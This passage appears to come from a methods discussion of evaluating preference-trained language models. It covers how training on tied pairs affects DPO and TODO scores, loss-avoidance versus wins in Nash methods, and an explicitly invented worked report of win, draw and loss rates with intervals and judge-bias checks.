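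The ties in these experiments were also artificial, based on an automatic metric or a model's own margins. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, used the Rao–Kupper formula with ties from two other sources. In their main experiment, a tie was a pair of UltraFeedback answers with the same quality score from GPT-4. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs, with ties making up between 0% and 30%. GPT-4 Turbo then scored the models' answers on MT-Bench:

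| Ties in training data | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. But its largest lead, on Mistral, came with no ties in the training data, and its score on that model fell as the share of ties grew. Without ties, the benefit must come from the draw threshold, which makes the model learn a wider gap between winners and losers. On Llama 3, a 20% share of ties gave the best score. The scores have no error margins, so differences of a tenth of a point may be noise.

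Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena. When 17% of the votes were ties, TODO's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. The corresponding test set in the UltraFeedback experiment contained only pairs with a winner, so it didn't test whether the model recognised ties.

Neither paper's main results show whether training on ties changes the draw rate at evaluation. Chen and colleagues report translation scores and win rates, and Guo and colleagues report accuracy and benchmark scores. Policies trained on ties stay closer to the base, so they might draw with it more often, but confirming this would require counting the draws.

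### Fewer losses or more wins

For a Nash method, avoiding losses is close to the stated goal. In their theoretical analysis, Hosseini and colleagues measure success by the duality gap, which is the best score any opponent gets against the policy minus the worst score the policy gets against any opponent. A policy that drew every comparison with every opponent would have a gap of zero, the best possible result, even though it never won. Nash-MD's fewer losses could therefore count as progress toward the method's goal. But the experiment used only one opponent, so it doesn't show that the policy became harder to beat in general.

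Avoiding losses may be the right aim where bad answers do serious harm, even if the new answers never beat a correct reference. But a claim that the method produces better answers needs more evidence than a higher expected win rate. More wins would support it, as would direct evidence of quality, such as fewer factual errors or higher expert ratings on a fixed scale. Direct evidence matters most when the opponent's answers are already correct and wins are hard to get. Researchers should choose their main measure before they see the results, so that they can't present fewer losses as the goal after wins fail to appear.

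### A worked report

This invented example shows how to report a comparison when draws are common. On 400 prompts, a judge compares the base policy's answers and the aligned policy's answers with the same reference answers. It judges each pair in both orders and may declare a tie. A policy wins or loses only if both verdicts agree on the winner, and every other result is a draw.

| | Win | Draw | Loss | EWR |
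|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 20.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Aligned policy | 22.0% | 50.0% | 28.0% | 47.0% |
| Change in points | +2.0 | +10.0 | −12.0 | +7.0 |
| 95% interval | −1.7 to +5.7 | +4.4 to +15.6 | −17.0 to −7.0 | +3.7 to +10.3 |

The three rates show that most of the gain came from fewer losses. With only the expected win rate, a reader might think that the aligned policy won on 7 more prompts in every 100. Given the intervals, the true change in the win rate could be nearly 6 points, so the results don't show that alignment added no wins.

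These intervals don't account for variation between training runs, and a single run could have made an unreliable method look dependable. The researchers therefore train the model twice more with different random seeds and find gains of 5.5 and 8.2 points.

The transition table gives the number of prompts:

| Base policy | Win after | Draw after | Loss after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 56 | 18 | 6 | 80 |
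| Draw | 24 | 112 | 24 | 160 |
| Loss | 8 | 70 | 82 | 160 |
| Total | 88 | 200 | 112 | 400 |

After alignment, 48 prompts got a worse result, including 24 that the base policy had won. The totals alone can hide this. Some of the 70 changes from a loss to a draw are due to chance, so alignment can't be credited with all of them. Between two runs of the base policy, about 40 prompts move from a loss to a draw and about 40 move the other way.

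Draws include prompts on which the judge declared a tie in both orders and prompts on which its two verdicts differed. The first kind rose from 100 for the base policy to 150 for the aligned policy, while the second fell from 60 to 50, so the increase in draws comes from consistent ties. The researchers also tested the judge on 100 pairs in which one answer lacked an important step, and it picked the complete answer in 94 of them. This makes it less likely that the judge missed clear differences in the extra draws.

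Results for each answer order show whether position bias caused the gain. The aligned policy's expected win rate is 49% when its answer comes first and 45% when it comes second. The base policy's figures are 42% and 38%. The judge slightly favours the first answer, but the gain is 7 points in both orders. If each policy had been tested in only one position, and those positions had differed, a reader could have mistaken part of this bias for an improvement.

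Finally, the researchers repeat the comparison with a weaker opponent. The base policy's win/draw/loss rates are 45/38/17, and the aligned policy's are 54/36/10. Wins rise by 9 points, with an interval of 4.3 to 13.7. A reader who saw only the first comparison might have concluded that the method could prevent losses but not produce wins.
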